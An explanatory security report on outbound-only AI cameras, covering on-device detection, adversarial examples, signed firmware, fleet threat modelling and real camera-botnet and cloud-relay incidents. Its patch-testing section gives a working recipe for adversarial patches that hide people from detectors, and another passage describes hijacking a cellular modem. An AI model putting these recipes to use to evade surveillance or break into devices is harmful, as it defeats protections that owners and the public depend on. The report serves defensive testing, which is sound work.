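# Securing AI cameras that accept no inbound connections: attacks on on-device vision and the safety of signed firmware updates

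## What the device consists of and what a signature proves

An AI camera sends its pictures to a vision model, a program trained on labelled images to find things such as people or vehicles. In older designs, the camera sends its video to a server that runs the model. Many current cameras run the model themselves, or on a small box beside them, and send out only a short report of what the model found. This is called on-device vision. Many of these cameras are also outbound-only, meaning they open every network connection themselves and accept none from outside.

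Because the camera accepts no inbound connections, a stranger on the internet cannot connect to it. Someone who can reach the camera in person can still show it something that makes the model give a wrong answer, or take it down and open it. Attackers can also target the firmware, because the camera regularly downloads new versions. Firmware here means the stored software that starts and runs the device, including the operating system.

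The example throughout this report is a hypothetical camera on a pole that detects people and vehicles at 15 frames a second. It belongs to a fleet of 5,000 identical cameras, each of which checks a server for updates once a day. Each camera runs its model about 1.3 million times a day, and the whole fleet about 6.5 billion times, so an error that affects one frame in a million would occur about 6,500 times a day across the fleet.

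### One frame, from lens to alert

The lens focuses light onto the image sensor, a chip with a grid of light-sensitive cells. Each cell measures only one colour, so an image processor fills in the missing colours and corrects the brightness to produce an ordinary picture.

*On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (Schappacher-Tilp, Kaehling and colleagues, 2026) describes a real monitoring camera similar to the example. The camera combines a Raspberry Pi computer, a Sony sensor and a Hailo accelerator, a chip that speeds up neural-network arithmetic. The sensor has 4056×3040 pixels. The software reads it at 2028×1520, crops the centre and shrinks the result to the 640×640 the model requires, which leaves about 3 percent of the sensor's pixel count. If the crop keeps the full height, a person 95 pixels tall on the sensor is 20 pixels tall in the model's input, and a quarter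 of the picture's width never reaches the model. A larger source picture does not give the model more pixels. In the timing tests of *Input Resolution Matters* (2026), the detector's input stayed at 640×640 while the source image varied from 320 to 1024 pixels wide.

The model is quantised, meaning it stores its numbers at low precision, typically as 8-bit integers with 256 possible values, so that it runs fast on a small chip. *On-Device Super-Resolution Imaging for a Low-Cost SPAD Array on a 640-KB-SRAM Microcontroller* (2026) describes the usual method for a very small device. The developers train the model on ordinary computers, convert it to 8-bit numbers, compile it to C code and build that code into the sensor's firmware. Anyone who replaces the firmware on such a device also replaces the model. The Hailo camera instead loads its model as a separate compiled file, which needs its own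 protection.

Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues measured 65 milliseconds per frame with the accelerator, or 15.2 frames a second, compared with about 2,000 milliseconds per frame on the main processor. Elsewhere, their paper reports only 7 to 12 frames a second, so 15 is probably near this hardware's maximum.

For each frame, the model produces candidate boxes, each with a class ("person", "car") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards every box that scores below a threshold, 0.25 in the Hailo camera, and merges boxes that overlap. To hide a person, an attacker therefore only has to lower the score to just below the threshold, such as 0.24.

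In the last step, the Hailo camera's software decides whether to raise an alert. It compares each frame's detections with those of the previous frame and creates an event when, for instance, the number of people rises from zero. It then suppresses repeats of the same event for five seconds. A single frame with a detected person is enough to raise an alert, so an attacker can cause a false alarm by fooling the detector in one frame. To avoid an alert, someone who walks through the view for ten seconds must go undetected in all 150 frames. A product that waits for several detections in a row is easier to evade but harder to trigger falsely.

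Much simpler hardware follows the same steps. The device in *Energy-Aware Multi-Exit TinyML for Smart Zero-Energy Devices* (2026) takes one photo at a time, resizes and quantises it, runs a person detector on a microcontroller and uses a small light to show whether it detected a person.

### Why the model runs on the camera

A camera that decides locally does not wait for a server, and it keeps working when the network fails. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) takes local processing furthest, with a circuit that reads the sensor's pins directly and needs the same number of clock cycles for every frame. The circuit outputs a decision of a few bytes. Sending decisions instead of video also saves bandwidth. The example camera's model input, at 640×640 pixels and 15 frames a second, is about 147 megabits per second before compression. Video compression greatly reduces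 this, but an alert is still far smaller, and the camera sends one only when something happens.

Cost and privacy also favour processing images on the camera. Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues put the price of hardware for real-time detection at under $100. They also note that recognisable footage is personal data under European law, so sending it to an outside cloud company requires a legal basis and a contract. Their camera discards each picture after detection and transmits only text. They call this privacy guarantee structural because no pixels exist at the stage where data leaves the device. This is true of their software, but the sensor still produces full pictures, and altered firmware could send them anywhere. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the firmware is protected.

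Running a vision model on the camera exposes more to attackers than running it on a server. Anyone who buys or steals a camera has the model, the firmware and whatever secrets the maker stored inside, whereas an outsider can at most submit pictures to a server and look at the answers. Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* that obtaining the firmware is often one of an attacker's first steps, because it reveals the software libraries and settings in use.

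This has happened to a product on the market. In The Security Ledger's *AI Surveillance* (2025), a podcast interview, the security researcher Jon Gaines and the YouTuber Benn Jordan discussed their examination of number-plate cameras made by the US company Flock Safety. Ban the Cams' *AI Surveillance* (2025), a summary on a campaign site, reports that they worked on second-hand hardware. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47822* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that these cameras had improper access control on the chip's debug interface, which engineers use to inspect and control the chip.

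Flock Safety (2025) replied that exploiting the published flaws takes physical access and intimate knowledge of the internal hardware. An attacker can reach a camera on a public pole, and can learn the hardware by studying a second-hand unit. Still, the need for physical access limits the damage. Opening one camera gives an attacker that camera, but the other 4,999 are out of reach unless it contains something they share. A careful maker can give every unit its own passwords and keys, but the vision model is normally the same in all of them.

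### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes it as a sample close to the original that changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose, often without a human noticing the difference.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known explanation of how such a small change can matter. The simplest kind of detector multiplies each number in the picture by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker changes every number by a small amount ε, always in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is how many numbers the picture contains. Because n can be very large, the score can fall a lot even when ε is tiny.

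With the example camera's input, n is 640 × 640 × 3, or 1,228,800. If the average weight is 0.001 and ε is one brightness level out of 255, about 0.004, the score falls by 4.8. A score that started at 2 would drop to −2.8. The logistic function converts these scores to confidences of 0.88 and 0.06 that a person is present. The second is below the 0.25 threshold, so the camera reports nobody, although no value in the picture changed by more than one level. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.004. A detector can therefore work well on noisy images and still fail when someone calculates the change.

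Goodfellow and colleagues found that the same method works on deep networks, even though they are not simple sums. They computed the gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, and changed every pixel by a fixed amount in that direction. With changes of a quarter of the brightness range, one network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images of handwritten digits, although people could still read them.

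Near-linear behaviour may not be the true cause. The theory requires ordinary images and their adversarial versions to lie in the same linear region of the network, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that they do not. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, report no consensus on the cause. The attacks work whichever explanation is right, but the sum above is best taken as an intuition for how tiny changes add up.

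An attacker needs a copy of the model to compute the gradient, which is why an opened camera is so useful. An attack that uses the model's weights is called a white-box attack, and one made without them is a black-box attack. An attacker without a copy can still design the input on a different model and hope that it also works on the target, which is called a transfer attack. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, images made on one network caused errors on a second network 40.9 percent of the time.

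An attacker on the street has a harder job than these experiments suggest, because they cannot change individual pixels by one level. They have to change the scene itself, usually with a printed or worn pattern called an adversarial patch, which must still work at different distances, in different lighting and after the camera processes the image. *Threat modeling physical AI* (2026), a blog post by Exein, which sells device security, points out that such an attack enters through the lens as light, so network defences cannot inspect it.

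### Hashes, keys and signatures

The device has to check that a firmware file it has downloaded is exactly the one its maker approved. The first tool for this is a hash function, which turns data of almost any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits whether the input is one word or a whole firmware file. According to NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), any change to the data will almost certainly change the hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash.

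A hash alone does not show where a file came from, because an attacker who replaces the firmware on a server can also replace the hash published beside it. Digital signatures address this problem with a pair of related numbers: a signing key, which the maker keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out the procedure. The maker hashes the firmware and combines the hash with the signing key to produce the signature. The camera, which carries the public key from the factory, hashes the file it received and uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. The check fails if even one bit of the file differs or if the signature was made with a different key.

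Public-key signatures suit a device that strangers can open, because the camera holds only the public key, which can check signatures but not make them. Moran and colleagues also allow very limited devices to use a shared secret, where the same key both makes and checks the proof. If all 5,000 cameras held the same secret, an attacker who opened one could forge updates for the whole fleet.

A valid signature proves that the holder of this key approved these exact bytes. It is easy to read more into it than that.

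| What happened | Result of the signature check |
|---|---|
| The download damaged part of the file | Fails |
| An attacker replaced the firmware with their own | Fails |
| The maker signed firmware that contains a security flaw | Passes |
| An attacker signed firmware with a stolen signing key | Passes |
| An attacker offered an old version that the maker once signed | Passes |
| The maker signed a model that misses people at night | Passes |
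| A person wore a pattern that hides them from the model | Passes, since no file has changed |

Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues (2018) warn in *Security Considerations for Code Signing* that an organisation can sign malicious code by mistake, through the actions of an insider or after an intrusion into its development systems. They treat a signature as the organisation's acceptance of the code, so its value depends on how carefully someone reviewed the code before it was signed. The device must check the version number separately, because an old version can still carry a valid signature.

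### How the camera receives commands and updates

Routers and firewalls commonly let traffic in only when it belongs to a connection that a device on the inside opened, so a server cannot start a connection to the camera. Moran and colleagues describe two basic ways for a device to learn of an update. In polling, the device checks with the server at intervals. In a server-initiated update, the server notifies the device. This is faster, but the device must stay reachable, often by keeping its entry in those routers and firewalls from expiring. An outbound-only camera can learn of updates about as quickly by opening a connection itself and holding it open.

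The example camera polls the update server once a day, sending its hardware type and firmware version. The server either replies that there is nothing new or sends a manifest, a signed file containing the new firmware's version, target devices, size and hash. The camera checks the manifest's signature, downloads the firmware, compares its hash with the one in the manifest and only then installs it. Commands, such as one to set a new confidence threshold, also arrive as replies to the camera's requests.

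Daily polling puts little load on the server, which gets one request about every 17 seconds if the fleet spreads its calls evenly. But an urgent fix takes an average of 12 hours and up to 24 hours to reach a camera, or longer if the camera is offline.

An outbound-only camera opens every connection itself, but it still receives data in the replies, including its firmware. An attacker who takes over the update server can put anything in the firmware reply without connecting to the camera. The signature check on the device is the defense against this.

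## Listing the ways into a device that accepts no connections

A threat model is a written list of who might attack a device, how they could reach it and what they would gain. For an outbound-only camera, the list is easiest to organise by channel, meaning any way for data to reach the camera or for a person to handle it. Each entry lists a channel, the access an attacker needs and the number of cameras one attack can reach. That number is important in a fleet because 5,000 identical cameras share most of their weaknesses.

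### What refusing connections removes

Refusing connections works best against worms, programs that spread from device to device by themselves. The best-known worm to infect cameras is Mirai, from 2016. The network operator Merit explains that each infected device scanned the internet for others that answered on Telnet, an old remote-login service, and then tried common default usernames and passwords. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* reports that infections doubled every 76 minutes at first and passed 65,000 within a day. Most of the infected devices appeared to be routers and cameras. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) puts the peak at 600,000 infections.

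The method still works. *Large-scale activity of “Dysphoria” botnet targeting IoT devices detected*, a notice on an Azerbaijani government security site, describes a newer botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that has reportedly infected about 200,000 routers, cameras and similar devices, partly by guessing passwords. There are also plenty of cameras left to attack. *21,786 Home Cameras, No Password, No Warning* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company Mysterium VPN found more than three million cameras and recorders reachable from the internet in May 2026. Of these, 21,786, or under 1 percent, were streaming live video without a login.

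If no program on a camera waits for connections, a worm has nothing to log in to, even if the factory password is "admin". A router that blocks incoming traffic also stops connections from the internet, but it doesn't protect the camera from an attacker who gets onto the local network.

The Kimwolf botnet spread this way. According to the news site Krebs on Security (2026), it infected more than two million devices, about two-thirds of them Android TV boxes, and many were behind home routers. Its operators sent requests into home networks through residential proxies, services that route a customer's traffic through other people's phones and TV boxes. There they found devices with a debugging service that accepted commands without a password. Company networks are exposed too. Infoblox's *Kimwolf Howls from Inside the Enterprise* found that nearly 25 percent of the firm's cloud customers had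 looked up Kimwolf's domain names, which suggests that proxies were running on their networks.

The camera itself therefore has to refuse connections, including those from other devices on the same network. Many cloud cameras accept them. The Wansview Q5, a popular home camera that Mager and Forte examined, needs a connection to its vendor's cloud but also offers its video directly to other devices on the local network.

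### What still reaches the camera

A camera that accepts no connections still takes in light through its lens, so an attacker can wear a pattern that hides them from it. A pattern that works on one of the 5,000 cameras will probably work on the others, but the wearer has to walk past each one.

The camera receives more than firmware in reply to its own requests. Before contacting the update server, it looks up the server's address by name, and it usually asks another server for the time. Someone who controls the router can answer the name lookup with the address of a different machine. Krebs on Security recalls that malware called DNSChanger did this kind of thing to more than half a million routers in 2012. The camera can detect the substitution by checking the server's certificate, a signed file that proves the server's identity. But certificates expire, so this check relies on the camera's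 clock. A false time can make the camera accept an expired certificate, or reject a valid one and stop receiving updates.

A camera that otherwise refuses inbound connections often accepts one during set-up. A new camera does not have the Wi-Fi password, so the installer supplies it through a QR code held up to the lens, over Bluetooth or through a temporary Wi-Fi network that the camera creates. With Bluetooth or temporary Wi-Fi, the camera normally accepts a connection from the installer's phone. A QR code avoids that connection, but the camera still has to parse the text in the code, and researchers have used a flaw in this step to run commands on a Wyze camera. The threat model should state how long set-up mode lasts and whether a passer-by can restart it by pressing a button.

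The camera's radio chips run their own firmware and process signals from nearby transmitters before the main software receives anything. A scan for open network services does not test these chips. Cellular cameras also have a SIM, the chip that identifies them to the mobile carrier. *The Weaponization of Cellular-Based IoT Technology*, by Heiland and Bindner, describes a flaw disclosed in 2025 in Kigen's built-in SIMs, which researchers used to extract the chip's identity certificate.

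Someone who opens a cellular device can send their own traffic over its trusted connection, as Heiland and Bindner showed in experiments. They cut into the wires between the device's main processor and its modem and added a small electronic switch. After the device had started normally and logged in to the carrier and its cloud services, they flipped the switch so that a laptop took the processor's place. The modem gave the laptop a network address and carried its traffic over the device's connection. In earlier work on a trail camera, they had read login data for its cloud storage from the same kind of internal wiring.

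An attacker who uses a stolen camera's modem can threaten the whole fleet. Some makers pay the carrier for a private network that leads straight to their internal servers, and Heiland and Bindner rate devices on such networks as the most at risk. Trend Micro's *Cellular IoT Vulnerabilities* notes that cellular devices generally have private addresses, which shield them from the internet, but an attacker using a stolen camera's modem is already on the private network. Signed firmware does not prevent this attack, because the attacker never changes the firmware. The maker has to limit what each camera's login can reach on the servers. Tamper protection would at least slow the attacker down, but TelcoNews reports that none of the devices in the study had any.

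Other physical routes need less skill. A thief who takes the memory card gets the stored video, and someone can insert a card with files for the camera to read. If the camera installs updates from cards, it must check those updates as strictly as downloaded ones.

An attacker can also compromise a device before the customer opens the box. Krebs on Security reports that a considerable share of unofficial Android TV boxes and digital photo frames come with malware already installed or require the buyer to install it. Malware could get into a camera through a supplier or factory, possibly before the maker signs the firmware.

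### Attacks through the vendor's cloud

An outbound-only camera usually depends on a relay to show live video on a phone. The camera and the phone each open a connection to the vendor's server, which passes data between them. The camera still accepts no inbound connections, but anyone the relay lets through can reach it.

Hunt.io's *Operation CameraSwarm* (2026) draws on files an attacker left on an open web server to document an attack on cameras from Dahua, a large Chinese manufacturer. Between 17 June and 22 July 2026, the attacker compromised at least 14,530 devices. The attacker got into 12,324 of them by guessing passwords at internet addresses, and 1,923 through two known flaws that bypass the login. The other 283 were behind routers, and the attacker reached them through Dahua's relay using only their serial numbers.

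The relay required credentials, but every Dahua app contained the same ones, so anyone who knew a camera's serial number could open a path to it. Once the prefix for a group of cameras was known, only five hexadecimal digits of the serial number remained to be guessed. That leaves 1,048,576 possibilities, few enough for a program to try them all.

Dahua told Hunt.io that reaching a camera through the relay does not by itself give control of it. Control still takes a valid password or one of the two login flaws, for which Dahua has offered a fix since October 2021. But according to a comment in the attacker's code, 89.4 percent of the live serial numbers gave an open channel with no login. The attacker's figure may not hold for Dahua cameras in general. The figure of 283 may also be too low. Hunt.io classes the 1,923 cameras as reachable by address but also says that those runs differed only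 in the serial prefix they searched, so some of these cameras may have been behind routers too.

On the 1,923 cameras, the attacker added an administrator account that survived a password change and, on most firmware, a factory reset. An account is a setting rather than part of the firmware, so a firmware signature check would not normally detect it. Hunt.io advises owners to remove the account, install current firmware and turn off the relay if they do not need it.

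In another case from 2026, an attacker did not have to contact the cameras. *Meari MQTT broker missing per-device subscribe ACL* (Beardsley, 2026) describes the message server used by cameras from Meari, whose products sell under many brand names. The server restricted who could send messages but did not check whether a recipient owned the camera concerned. Anyone with an ordinary account could therefore receive alerts from all customers' cameras, with links to pictures.

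PetaPixel's *Anyone Could Have Been Watching Your Kids on Certain Baby Monitors* (2026) reports that the researcher Sammy Azdoufal found 1.1 million accessible Meari cameras after extracting a single key from the company's Android app. The pictures were on unprotected servers with public web addresses. PetaPixel describes this as remote viewing of the cameras, but Beardsley's advisory on the message server covers only access to alerts and image links, with no ability to alter anything. Meari said attackers could intercept messages "under specific technical conditions". It closed the main vulnerability but did not say how many cameras were affected. Consumer Reports warns that owners are still at risk until they install firmware 3.0.0 or later.

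The Dahua relay and the Meari server both checked that the caller was a real app or a real customer, but not that the customer owned the camera. The example fleet's server should check ownership each time someone reads data or sends a command, and identify cameras by long random numbers instead of serial numbers.

Such checks do not help if an intruder gains the vendor's control over the cameras. Fortune (2021) reported a breach at the camera company Verkada that exposed cameras at customers including Cloudflare and Okta. Cloudflare's own network defences did not prevent this access, and the company shut down the cameras in all its offices when it heard of the breach.

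### Checking that the camera takes no inbound connections

A camera designed to accept no connections can still accept them when it ships. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* found at least 60 of Flock Safety's Condor cameras, which can follow and zoom in on people, open to anyone on the internet without a login. Visitors could watch live video, download 30 days of recordings, read logs and change settings. The reporter stood in front of one in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself on his phone. Benn Jordan and Jon Gaines, who had earlier examined Flock's number-plate cameras, found many of the exposed devices through Shodan, a public search engine for internet-connected equipment.

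Flock Safety's *Update on Limited Condor Device Configuration Issue* (2025) says that a "troubleshooting-only debug interface" was temporarily accessible on a very small number of devices, and that the company had corrected the problem and told the affected customers. It also says that the interface did not allow camera control, whereas 404 Media describes administrator panels with settings that anyone could change. Both could be true if the panels did not let anyone steer the camera. Flock's other defence, that the video was comparable to what anyone can see from a public road, is weaker because viewers could also watch footage from the previous 30 days.

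The interface was meant for troubleshooting, so a review of the camera's intended functions could easily have missed it. A test has to look for whatever is running. The most direct method is to log in to a development unit and list every program that is waiting for a connection, including those that accept connections only from within the camera. Dahua's relay connected to services from inside the camera, and Krebs on Security describes a TV box whose debugging service was open to attackers because the same box ran proxy software.

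The tester then checks the result from outside, starting on the local network. With a laptop beside the camera and no firewall between them, the tester tries all 65,535 TCP ports, the numbered entry points for ordinary connections, and then the same range for UDP, a simpler protocol that needs a separate scan. After scanning the camera in normal operation, the tester repeats both scans on a new camera, in set-up mode, during an update and after a factory reset.

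The tester next scans the camera from the internet. If the camera is behind a router, a clean result may be due to the router rather than the camera, so at least one test unit needs a public address with nothing in front of it. The tester also checks whether the camera has sent the router a request to let traffic in. Many home routers accept such requests automatically, so a camera can become reachable from the internet without its owner knowing.

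For a cellular camera, the tester uses a second SIM with the same carrier and contract type to try to reach the camera's private address. The carrier's address translation keeps out traffic from the internet, but some carriers let their subscribers' devices reach one another. On a private network, the tester should also check which of the maker's servers the second SIM can reach.

IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, needs its own test. Under the older system, the devices in a home usually share one public address, so outsiders cannot normally reach them. Under IPv6, each device usually has its own public address, so only a firewall keeps outsiders out. Rye, Levin and Beverly (2025), in *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?*, scanned homes and small offices worldwide and got answers from 14.9 million addresses inside them. In the networks where the distances to the inside and outside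 addresses could be compared, 65 percent of the inside addresses appeared to belong to the router itself. But the scan also found 4,659 addresses with the login page of a Dahua camera, while a Shodan search for the same page returned nothing, so a clean Shodan result is weak evidence that a camera is closed.

Outbound requests can also help an attacker find a camera on IPv6. IPv6 has far too many addresses to scan them all, but a camera that asks for the time reveals its address to whoever runs the time server. Rye and colleagues located active networks by running 34 time servers, but for ethical reasons they did not scan the exact addresses that contacted them. They also found devices that had chosen a random address, as recommended, and then accepted a second, easily guessed one from the router. The tester should scan every address the camera holds, even if the camera does not answer a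 ping, the usual test of whether a device is online.

Any update can reopen a port, so the maker should run these scans on every new firmware version before signing it, and repeat the outside scans on a sample of installed cameras. Port scans cannot find a fault like Dahua's or Meari's, so the tester also creates a second customer account with no rights to the camera and tries to read its messages and open its video using only the serial number.

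### The table for the example camera

Suppose the example camera uses a mobile connection, takes its settings over Bluetooth at installation and stores clips on a memory card. Signed firmware here means the camera checks the maker's signature before installing an update and again each time it starts.

| Channel | Access needed, and who might have it | Cameras reached at once | Does signed firmware help? |
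|---|---|---|---|
| Light through the lens | A place in the camera's view; any passer-by | One, or a few with overlapping views | No |
| Name lookup and time replies | Control of the network path; an intruder at the carrier | Up to all cameras on that carrier | Only against false updates |
| Update replies | Control of the update server or the path to it | Up to 5,000 | Yes, unless the attacker has the signing key or a flawed old version passes |
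| Cloud commands and video | A stolen staff login or a server that fails to check ownership | Up to 5,000 | No, genuine firmware carries out the command |
| Bluetooth set-up | A position within radio range while set-up mode is on | One | Against replaced firmware, but not against changed settings |
| Radio chips | A transmitter nearby and a flaw in the chip | Those within range | Only if the camera also checks the chip's firmware |
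| Debug port or memory card | Hands on the camera; a thief or a dishonest installer | One, or more if it holds a shared secret | Against replaced firmware, but not against copying of data |
| Modem of an opened camera | Hands on one camera and some electronics skill | One, or up to 5,000 if the servers trust it too far | No |
| Supply chain before signing | Access to a supplier or the maker's build system | Up to 5,000 | No, the maker signs the malicious code |
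| A service left open by mistake | The camera's address; anyone who can reach it | Every camera with the same fault | No |

If opening a camera and copying its memory takes ten minutes, all 5,000 would take about 830 hours, plus travel between poles. A stolen staff login could reach the same cameras in an afternoon. The maker should therefore secure the cloud service, the update system and the build system first, and make sure that an opened camera contains nothing that could be used to attack the others. Attacks through the lens reach few cameras at a time, but they need the least access of any in the table.

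## Testing the model against printed and worn patterns

An attack through the lens needs little more than a printer, so the maker of the example camera should try it before an attacker does. The test must measure how often a person wearing a pattern can cross the camera's view without triggering an alert, compared with the same person carrying a plain sheet of paper. The tester also needs to know how to make a strong pattern, because a camera that withstands a weak one may still fail against a better one.

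### How an attacker makes a patch

An adversarial patch usually starts as a square of random colours. A program pastes it onto photographs of people, runs the detector and computes how each pixel of the patch affects the confidence score. It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats this with new photographs until the score stops falling.

The objective function is the number the program tries to make as small as possible. For a hiding attack, which makes a real object go undetected, a typical form is:

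J(p) = E[ C( T(x ⊕ p) ) ] + a·S(p) + b·R(p)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The patch, with three colour values between 0 and 1 for each pixel |
| x | A training photograph that contains a person |
| x ⊕ p | The photograph with the patch pasted onto the person |
| T | A random change of distance, angle and lighting |
| C | The detector's confidence that a person is present |
| E | The average over many photographs and many random changes |
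| S(p), R(p) | Penalties for patterns that are too finely detailed or hard to print |
| a, b | Weights that set how much the two penalties count |

Averaging over T is called expectation over transformation. Without it, the program would find a pattern that works in one exact position and fails when the wearer takes a step. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes TriPatch, an attack on person detectors. Its program rotates, scales and tilts each picture, multiplies its brightness by a random factor near 1 and adds random noise.

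A low average does not guarantee that the patch works everywhere. Suppose one patch brings the confidence to 0.20 at each of three distances, and another brings it to 0.02, 0.02 and 0.50. The second patch's average is lower, at 0.18, so the program selects it. But the example camera, with its threshold of 0.25, would miss someone wearing the first patch at all three distances and detect someone wearing the second at one of them. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point and counts a success only when the patch works on the untransformed picture.

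The smoothness penalty S(p) is often the total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. If P(i, j) is the value in row i and column j, the total variation is the sum of |P(i, j+1) − P(i, j)| + |P(i+1, j) − P(i, j)| over the whole patch. Printing and photographing blur fine detail, so a pattern that depends on sharp contrasts between single pixels loses its effect. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed this term and measured the detectors' mean average precision, an accuracy score from 0 to 100 that falls as an attack gets stronger. The score for Faster R-CNN rose from 29.3 to 37.8, so the patch had become weaker. The scores for two other detectors changed by less than 1.5 points.

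The printability penalty R(p) keeps the patch's colours within the range a printer can reproduce. Yan and colleagues use (μ − 0.5)² + max(0, m − σ), where μ is the average of all values in the patch, σ is their spread and m is the smallest spread that avoids a penalty. The first term penalises very dark and very bright patches, and the second penalises patches that are close to a uniform grey. For a more exact limit, a tester can print a colour chart, photograph it with the camera and allow only the colours that are clearly distinct in the photo.

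The choice of C also matters. TriPatch lowers the mean confidence of all boxes the detector labels as a person. The example camera needs only one box above the threshold to raise an alert, so its tester should lower the highest score instead. TriPatch is also designed to shift the boxes away from the person's true position. That could disrupt a system that tracks people, but a camera that only counts them would still raise an alert.

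An appearing attack does the opposite by making the model report an object that is not there. The program raises the confidence of a "person" box where the poster hangs.

A white-box attacker can minimise J on the target model, while a transfer attacker has to use another model. The maker has the weights and should always include a white-box patch in the tests, since an attacker who extracts the model from a stolen camera could make the same patch.

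### Three attacks on four commercial cars

The best evidence about finished products comes from cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (NDSS 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 that recognise traffic signs. They used three published hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use printed stickers to stop a detector from recognising a sign. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers against two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

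One car recognised stop signs, two recognised speed limits and one recognised both, which gave the team five functions to attack. With three attacks and two detectors, there were 30 combinations. The team tested each one three times on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, driving at 5 miles an hour from about 50 metres away.

The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, the car missed the sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent reported in the original papers' transfer tests.

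Both successes were against one car's stop-sign function, where two of six combinations worked every time. None of the six worked against the same car's speed-limit function. RP2, one of the successful attacks, had the lowest published transfer rate of the three, at 18.9 percent. FTE had the highest, at 89.8 percent, but failed on every car, although its inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial vehicle. A maker therefore cannot tell from published rates which attack will work on its own product.

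Poor reproduction probably does not explain why the attacks failed. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three because the code was not public, but their versions succeeded in 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7 percent of cases on the models used to design the attacks, compared with 63.5, 60.5 and 98.8 percent in the original papers.

Three runs per combination is a small sample. An attack that works 63 percent of the time would still fail three times in a row in about one case in twenty. The low speed may also have helped the cars recognise the sign. At 5 miles an hour a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, but at 25 miles an hour it takes less than 5, so it has far fewer chances to recognise the sign.

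### Why one detection can decide the outcome

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars stored the locations of signs they had detected, which makes it harder to hide a sign from them. The researchers showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. The car treated the sign as present until it had passed that place. The researchers call this spatial memorisation. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

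To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. The example camera has no such memory, but the same logic applies because it raises an alert as soon as the number of people rises from zero.

If f₁ to fₘ are the chances that an attack succeeds at each of m moments, and the moments are independent, the chances over the whole approach are:

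Hiding = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

Appearing = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

If a hiding attack works 90 percent of the time at each of 20 moments, the chance that it works at all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If an appearing attack works 10 percent of the time at each moment, the chance that it works at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

Real frames are not independent, because two pictures taken a fifteenth of a second apart are almost identical and a pattern that works in one will usually work in the next. If all 20 results always agreed, hiding would succeed 90 percent of the time and appearing 10 percent. If the 20 moments fell into four groups, with identical results inside each group, the figures would be 66 and 34 percent. The independent formula is plainly wrong for the 150 frames of a ten-second walk past the example camera, where it gives hiding a chance of 0.9¹⁵⁰,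 or about one in seven million.

Failures can also cluster at one distance. If a pattern works in every frame except those between 5 and 10 metres, and everyone who approaches must cross that stretch, the pattern never hides anyone, however good its average looks. RP2 came close to this. In a white-box test with printed stickers outdoors, it succeeded in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10 percent of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Wang and colleagues used a version of the hiding formula to estimate success over the whole approach:

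| Attack, made on the target detector | Average success per frame | Estimated success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

These estimates treat separate moments as independent, so the true figures could be higher. On six other detectors, the stickers' average success rate was 39.1 percent per frame but an estimated 12.6 percent per approach. SIB's appearing version had an estimated success rate of 64.2 percent on those detectors, compared with 12.4 percent for hiding. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper involving some of the same researchers, describes fake signs designed with an image generator and reports an average success rate of 83.3 percent in physical tests.

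Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is one major factor in the car results, but it does not explain all of them. The one car without memory resisted every attack, and the car that missed stop signs had memory. Something else in the cars, such as the models themselves, must also have stopped the attacks.

### Transfer to other detectors and to quantised models

Research from 2025 and 2026 reports much better transfer than the car test, mostly on stored pictures. Yan and colleagues made TriPatch patterns on each of eight detectors and tested them on all eight. On a scale where each detector's result on unaltered pictures is 100, every pairing scored below 45 on one standard set of pedestrian photographs. The test does not show how much of that drop a blank square would have caused by covering part of the person.

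Zhu and colleagues included blank squares for comparison. They made one patch using both YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, so that it would not depend on the peculiarities of either, and then tested it on a third detector, SSD. On a large set of everyday photographs, SSD scored 56.9 with a grey square, 52.1 with a white one and 32.1 with the adversarial patch. The pattern itself therefore lowered SSD's score by about 20 points more than the white square did.

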